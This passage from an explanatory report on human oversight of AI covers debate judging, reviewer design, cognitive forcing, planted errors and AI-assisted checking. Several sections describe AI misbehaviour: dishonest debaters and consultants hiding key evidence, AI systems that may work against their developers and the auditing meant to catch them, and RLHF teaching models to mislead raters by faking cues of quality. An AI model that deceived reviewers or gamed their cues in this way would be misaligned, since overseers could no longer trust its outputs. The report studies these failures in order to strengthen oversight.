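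In consultancies, judges' most common problem was failing to get a dishonest consultant to reveal the key evidence. This contributed to 52% of wrong verdicts in Michael's study and 74% in Khan's. A judge who asks for contrary evidence and receives none can't easily tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to present that evidence.

The judges seem to have relied mainly on quotations. When Khan and colleagues surveyed their judges, 13 of the 16 who replied said so, and none said they usually decided after the first round. These self-reports may be unreliable, like the stocking shoppers' reasons, but a test with AI judges also suggests that quotations matter, since accuracy fell when debaters could argue but not quote. Carro's debaters had no verified quotations, which may be one reason Carro's judges did much worse than Khan's, though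 the judges' training and the questions also differed.

### Which argument changed the judge's mind?

Comparing judges' accuracy before and after a debate shows whether they improved, but not what persuaded them. A judge might switch to the right answer because of a decisive quotation, because the debater arguing against it sounded evasive, or because the debater arguing for it happened to speak last.

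Michael and colleagues came closest to recording this. Their judges wrote comments and gave probabilities at every turn. In 8% of the wrongly judged debates, these records show a "last-minute swing", in which a judge changed sides and immediately ended the debate. But the team published the probabilities mainly as measures of calibration and of how much judges learned per round. The judges also read a speech from each side before giving a new probability, so a change can't be traced to one debater.

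A more detailed record would ask for a probability after every speech, and have the judge think aloud while reading. The size of each change is easier to compare in log-odds:

change = ln(pₜ/(1 − pₜ)) − ln(pₜ₋₁/(1 − pₜ₋₁))

Here pₜ is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after speech t. On this scale, moving from 90% to 95% counts for more than moving from 50% to 55%, because it halves the remaining doubt. In the following invented record, the question is whether a ship's engineer in a story sabotaged the engine. The true answer is that she did.

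| The judge has just read | Probability of sabotage | Change in log-odds | Thought aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question | 50% | | Has no idea |
| The dishonest debater's opening | 35% | −0.62 | An accident would explain the crew's panic |
| The honest debater's opening | 40% | +0.21 | The motive is plausible, but where is the proof? |
| The dishonest debater's reply | 30% | −0.44 | This debater sounds sure of the details |
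| The honest debater's reply, quoting a passage in which she hides the spare valve | 80% | +2.23 | Why would she hide it before anything broke? |
| The dishonest debater's last speech | 75% | −0.29 | Moving it for safety is possible, but odd |

This record shows that almost all of the rise from 50% to 75% came from one speech, and the judge's comment suggests that the quotation was responsible. It also shows that the dishonest debater's confident tone had some effect, which can't be seen from the final verdict. A study that recorded only the start and end would show only the overall rise.

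The quotation might still not have caused the jump, because the same speech contained other arguments. Researchers could show the debate to new judges without the quotation and see whether the jump disappears. They could also vary which side speaks last. *Models of Humans for Adjudicating AI Debate*, an ongoing project that had aimed for a first version by September 2026, describes related experiments on biases, in which an advantage, such as a type of argument, is moved from one side to the other to see whether the winner changes.

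Asking judges for a probability after every speech could change how they judge. They might read more carefully than usual, or stick to an early number to appear consistent. Some judges should therefore give a probability only at the end, so that researchers can compare the two groups' accuracy. Thinking aloud could also change how people judge, so researchers should make the same comparison between judges who do it and judges who don't.

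## Designing oversight around what reviewers can do

Once designers know where reviewers go wrong, they can change the task instead of telling reviewers to try harder. Duolingo did this when it rewrote its proctors' guidelines, as did the researchers who asked moderators about accuracy or listed a task's requirements beside a web agent's trace. Designers can choose what reviewers see and in what order, who reviews, how long they have, and what they learn afterwards about their mistakes.

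Programmers who missed silent faults in an agent's code had often checked it only in general ways. A list of the requirements that no test covers would probably help them more than a reminder to test more. A company could check this by planting the same faults in code reviewed by programmers with and without the list, then counting both catches and false alarms. Most of the designs in this table still need a similar test.

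| Choice | Finding | Possible design | Possible drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to show | Programmers seldom think of the case the agent forgot | List the requirements that no test covers | Programmers may assume the list is complete |
| In what order | Radiologists often adopt a wrong rating from an AI | Ask for their own rating first | It takes longer, and people may cling to a first guess |
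| To whom | Advanced programmers fixed more silent faults than beginners | Send risky changes to advanced programmers | There are few of them, and they may become overloaded |
| For how long | Moderators with 19 seconds an item leave the complicated ones | Allow more time for hard items | Somebody has to decide which items are hard |
| With what feedback | Mammogram readers learn of false alarms sooner than of missed cancers | Plant errors and tell reviewers which they missed | Reviewers may learn only the kinds of error planted |

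### The UK AI Security Institute's questions

In *Cognitive Science*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) sets out a research agenda on people whose ratings train a model that knows more than they do. It treats getting good ratings from them as a problem of mechanism design, the study of rules that lead to a good collective result even when the participants are fallible. For example, UK AISI asks whether a developer should give more weight to confident ratings or to raters whose confidence matches their accuracy. It also asks whether it helps if raters discuss an output first, and whether taking more time improves their ratings enough to make up for having fewer of them. In theory, people should decide quickly when a choice is very easy or very hard and spend their time on the choices in between. UK AISI asks whether they do so when judging AI outputs.

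When independent raters choose between two answers, the best weight for each rater's vote is ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the rater's chance of being right. A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, slightly more than the combined weight of five raters who are each right 60% of the time (0.41 each). But this requires knowing p, and raters' confidence is an uneven guide to it, more reliable for debate judges than for programmers checking an agent's code. Discussion may make raters more confident without making them more accurate, as it did with debate judges.

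A second part of the agenda concerns AI systems that may be working against their developers. For these systems, UK AISI expects automated filters to pick out suspicious actions and people to confirm them before anyone takes a step with serious downsides. These human auditors might see nearly all harmless activity, often in code they don't know. The agenda calls for trials of different auditing procedures and ways to keep auditors attentive when faults are rare.

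### Four conditions for effective oversight

In the summer of 2025, specialists in computing, psychology, philosophy and law spent a week at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, working out what makes human oversight effective. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, define oversight as monitoring AI-supported tasks and intervening in them in order to reduce risks sufficiently. Its effectiveness depends on four things:

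- epistemic access, or the information needed to recognise a problem
- causal power, or the means to do something about it
- self-control, which includes being alert enough to direct one's own attention
- fitting intentions, or wanting to do the job properly

Each was weak in at least one of the cases described earlier.

| Condition | Where it was weak | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Access to information | Bone-age radiologists who disagreed with the AI could only look at the same X-ray again | Install the software that highlights the parts of the X-ray behind the estimate |
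| Power to act | Down-ranking a post took moderators four steps, and removing it took two | Make both take two steps |
| Self-control | Testers rejected fewer dangerous commands after 50 permission prompts | Ask for permission only when a command is risky |
| Fitting intentions | Some child-welfare screeners accepted scores they doubted because managers tracked rejections | Track mistaken acceptances too |

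The EDPS gives another example of the last condition, an experiment with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. They were no more likely to follow recommendations from a fair AI system than from a discriminatory one, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Better information about the AI would not have changed their goals.

The four conditions come from philosophical argument rather than experiments, and they are broad. After almost any missed fault, someone could say that the reviewer lacked access to the right information. The conditions are therefore more useful as a checklist for finding weak points than for predicting how many faults reviewers will catch. Langer and colleagues also point out that the law alone can't settle how much risk reduction is enough, because that is a value judgement. They suggest evaluating oversight by comparing designs and measuring,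 for instance, how many wrong outputs people detect, how long they take to resolve a problem, and their workload.

### Graders who graded everything again

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) studied how experts respond to this role. They invited 12 people with grading experience, in four groups of three, to two workshop sessions. In the first, participants had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system that had graded 82 answers from a programming course or a psychology exam, which left less than 15 seconds per answer. They then discussed what they had done, and in the second session they designed a better interface on paper.

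Most participants started by grading every answer themselves and comparing their points with the AI's. They found this frustrating and inefficient because they still had to read everything. One said the layout of the answers had brought back old grading habits. On reflection, participants proposed checking only some of the tests, such as those with full marks or none, those with unusual answers, and those just below the pass mark.

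Two of the four groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each test and kept only a button for finishing the whole task, to stop themselves from grading everything again. One of these groups also separated finding errors from correcting them. All four added ways to sort or group the tests, and one participant wanted to start where the AI was least confident.

Removing the accept button makes sense if most tests don't need a human reader, because the button can then be a distraction. But without it, the system has no record of which tests somebody checked. In other jobs, requiring a decision can be a safeguard. Breast-screening readers had to enter one for every woman, and this may be one reason their cancer detection held up over long runs.

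The tests a reviewer chooses to check determine which mistakes they can find. One participant, who concentrated on tests with full marks, could only find points the AI had wrongly awarded, and felt bad about always lowering students' scores. Another, who looked for students the AI might have failed unfairly, had a better experience. Reviewers would need a random sample to learn how often the AI made each kind of mistake. The EDPS recommends representative samples, with extra checks where the risk is high or the system is unsure. It warns that if people review a sample only after the decisions take effect, the harm may already have happened.

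Faas and colleagues drew 12 design considerations from the workshops and a psychological theory of good work. These include making the overseer's role clear, showing the effect of each intervention, and providing varied work and contact with colleagues. Some considerations can conflict. For example, one group wanted the AI to appear as a penguin that danced when a student answered well, but the researchers warn that a likeable character could make people rely on the AI too much. The study did not measure how many grading mistakes people caught, so it is better evidence of how people approach oversight than of which interface works.

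### Making people think before they accept advice

The EDPS's suggestion that reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the system's is a form of cognitive forcing, a step that makes people think about a decision before they accept advice. Doctors already used checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose when Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI. They argued that people form a general opinion of how competent an AI is and follow its suggestions accordingly, rarely studying each explanation it gives.

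In their experiment, 199 people on the crowd-work site Amazon Mechanical Turk looked at pictures of meals. They had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with a lower-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. With cognitive forcing, participants had to click a button to see the suggestion, make their own decision first, or wait 30 seconds. The table covers only the choice of which ingredient to remove.

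| | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing made people less likely to follow bad advice, but when the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people without any AI. The overall score rose by only 1 percentage point. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the gain of 19 points on those questions should have added almost 5 points to the total. The difference implies that people did about 5 points worse when the AI was right, probably because they rejected some good advice. At these rates, cognitive forcing would lower overall accuracy if the AI were wrong less than about a fifth of the time. It could still be worthwhile if missing a fault does far more harm than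 rejecting a correct output.

The three forcing designs did not differ reliably. People found them more complex than immediate suggestions, and the more people liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. A company that chose the design users preferred could easily pick a less safe one.

Buçinca and colleagues also found that forcing helped people who enjoy demanding thinking more than it helped others, at least on the harder measure. Among those who enjoy it, the share who got both choices right despite a wrong suggestion rose from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. The two groups gained about equally on the easier measure of finding the right ingredient.

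In 2025, Sander de Jong and colleagues tested partial explanations, which leave out some of the AI's reasoning so people must complete it themselves. These reduced overreliance, but not for everyone or on every task. In *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, de Jong (2026) reports that people engaged with the partial explanations when they felt able to work out the answer and otherwise relied on the AI. This is a serious limitation for scalable oversight, which is meant for questions that people can't easily work out.

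These methods also take time. A 30-second wait per item would add 12.5 hours to a moderator's shift of 1,500 items. De Jong expects people to get used to repeated prompts and respond without thinking, and experts may find the extra step tedious. Most studies of these methods lasted a single session, so little is known about whether the benefits last. Professionals who reflect only when the software prompts them may even lose the habit of reflecting on their own.

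Making answers easier to check could avoid some of these drawbacks. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) found that explanations could reduce overreliance without forcing, and argues that the effect depends on whether they make checking easier. For example, a grader can confirm in seconds that a court case exists if the chatbot's answer links to it in a database, but not if the answer only has a paragraph explaining why the case is relevant.

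*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) objects that even with cognitive forcing, the machine explains only the option it recommends. It proposes giving people evidence for and against each option instead of a recommendation. A proctor, for example, might see signs that a candidate was copying alongside signs that they were composing an answer. This would help with false alerts only if the software searched equally thoroughly for both kinds of evidence.

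### The value of a second reviewer

A common safeguard for important decisions is to have a second person check them, which the EDPS calls the four-eyes principle. The second person can review the first person's decision, or both can judge the case without knowing what the other decided.

The numbers in this example are invented, except for the catch rate, which is the share of silent faults that programmers fixed in the experiment with planted errors. Of 10,000 outputs, 100 are faulty. The first reviewer catches 39% of the faults and misses 61. The reviewer also rejects 495 of the 9,900 sound outputs, a false-alarm rate of 5%, so only 39 of the 534 rejections (7%) are justified. A second reviewer then checks the 9,466 outputs that passed.

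| Second reviewer | Further faults caught | Faults left | Hours per further fault, at one minute an output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61 | – |
| Equally skilled and independent | 24 | 37 | 7 |
| Relies on the same cues and catches a tenth of what remains | 6 | 55 | 26 |

Both second reviewers spend about 158 hours on the work, but the independent one finds four times as many faults. Under the earlier formula for two overlapping checks, the other reviewer's misses have a correlation of about 0.74 with the first reviewer's, compared with zero for the independent reviewer.

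A second, independent reviewer would also wrongly reject about 470 more sound outputs, bringing the total to 965. If the company stopped an output only when both reviewers rejected it, false alarms would fall to about 25, but the reviewers would stop only 15 of the 100 faulty outputs.

Hiding the first reviewer's verdict keeps it from swaying the second, but doesn't help if the same fluent summary reassures them both. Giving them different jobs may work better. For a chatbot's legal answer, one reviewer could look up every citation while the other works out the conclusion from the law without reading the chatbot's reasoning.

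### Planted errors as quality control

In real work, a company wouldn't know that reviewers had missed 61 faults, but it can estimate their catch rate by planting errors, as some operators of X-ray screening do. Their software, Threat Image Projection, inserts fictional threats at unpredictable intervals and immediately shows screeners whether they caught each one. The EDPS describes it as a way to keep people attentive when real threats are rare, and cites research in which exposure to failures during training reduced automation bias.

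If reviewers catch a share p of n planted errors, the 95% confidence interval is approximately

p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n)

A reviewer who catches 39 of 100 planted errors probably has a true catch rate between 29% and 49%, or about ten points either way. Halving that margin would take 400 planted errors. With 100 errors each, a reviewer who caught 39% and another who caught 50% might be equally good.

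Planting 100 errors in a batch of 10,000 outputs also raises the share of faulty ones from 1% to about 2%. This may weaken the rarity effect and help reviewers catch more of the real faults. If so, safety improves, but the estimate no longer describes reviewing without planted errors. The company must also withdraw every planted error that reviewers miss, so that a deliberate bug doesn't end up in a customer's software.

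The ten-point margin accounts only for chance, and it applies to real errors only if the planted ones resemble them. They may not, since people plant errors they can think of, while the real errors that reach a reviewer have often survived an agent's own tests. The choice of errors can matter far more than the margin, as it did in the programming experiment. A company could plant real errors that were discovered after a reviewer had passed them, although this would leave out errors nobody noticed.

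A method ecologists use to count animals can estimate the number of faults without planted errors. Two reviewers separately check all the outputs. If they find n₁ and n₂ faults, with m found by both, the estimated total is n₁n₂/m. If there are 100 faults and each reviewer catches 39, two independent reviewers would have about 15 in common, giving an estimate of 101. If they relied on the same cues and both missed the same 55 faults, they would have 33 in common, and the estimate would be only 46. The method is therefore most misleading when reviewers share a blind spot, which planted errors of the right kind could reveal.

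### How a cue becomes a training target

Training a model on reviewers' verdicts can make the cues they rely on less informative. Suppose half of a model's answers include detailed references, and 80% of those answers are correct, compared with 50% of the others. A reviewer without time to check the facts will pick correct answers more often by preferring those with references. The reward model learns this preference, and reinforcement learning then encourages the language model to add references to every answer, since that is easier than getting more answers right. If the model's overall accuracy stays at 65%, answers with references are now correct only 65% of the time, and the references no longer help reviewers choose.

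This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. In the lens model, raters would still give the cue the same weight, b, after its connection with quality, w, had fallen to zero. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) found that training on human approval can make a model's wrong answers more convincing without making the model correct more often.

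Developers can reduce the problem by rewarding things that are harder to fake, such as quotations that appear in their source or code that passes tests the model hasn't seen. They can also have experts examine a sample of answers without a time limit. The results should be kept out of training, because training on them would reward the model for producing the cues the experts favour.

The same risk applies to cognitive task analysis. An interviewer who records what good reviewers look for may produce an excellent checklist for training new staff. But if a developer trains a model against an automated judge built from that checklist, the model may learn to display each sign of quality whether or not the answer is good. UK AISI asks whether tone, confidence or crispness can help non-experts recognise trustworthy AI answers, as they sometimes can with human experts. Any such signal would be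 safest if developers used it only to check answers, not to train models.

### Better support for people or more checks by AI

If people miss so much, developers could hand more of the checking to AI. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind compared the options for judging whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. An AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of attempts that agreed. The researchers recruited human raters through Prolific without selecting them for fact-checking skill. The answer key came from more carefully made human ratings.

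| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person, on average | 75.1% |
| The majority of several people | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | 89.3% |
| AI when confident, people with search results and quoted evidence otherwise | 91.3% |

People were less accurate than the AI overall, but they still improved the result from 87.7% to 89.3%. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. The gain may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the 62% cutoff for giving one of the best results on the same sentences used to measure the gain.

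The researchers also found that search results and quoted passages helped people when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong, while seeing the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence led people to rely on it too much. But as raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping and the more leading kinds of assistance made them less accurate. A company would therefore have to retest its design as its reviewers gained experience.

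Sending only the doubtful cases to people also leaves the AI's confident mistakes uncorrected. Jain and colleagues' figures imply that the AI made about 236 mistakes, about 125 of them on sentences that no person would see. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but they might also leave fewer cases where an ordinary rater could do better.

There is a strong case for using AI for repetitive checks. It doesn't get tired, and Anthropic's automated check blocked far more dangerous commands than the company's testers did. The main objection is that an AI checker may share blind spots with the AI it checks, especially if both come from the same developer. Human reviewers add the most when they have information the model lacks, as the child-welfare screeners did. They add the least when they read the same text as the model but have less time and knowledge.

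An AI check and a human reviewer can also work in sequence. Suppose the AI check flags 90 of the 100 faulty outputs in the earlier illustration and 5% of the sound ones, and the reviewer decides which of the 585 flagged outputs to stop. Faulty outputs now make up 15% of what the reviewer sees instead of 1%, and the reviewer can spend 17 minutes on each output instead of one without taking more time overall. If this raises the reviewer's catch rate to 80%, they stop 72 faulty outputs. If the rate stays at 39%, they stop only 35, fewer than the 39 they would have caught without the AI check, because a faulty output is now stopped only if the AI check flags it and the reviewer then catches it.

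The other 10 faults are among 9,415 outputs that nobody reviews. A random sample of 500 of those would contain about half a fault on average. To find out how many faults the AI check misses, the company would have to plant errors for it too.
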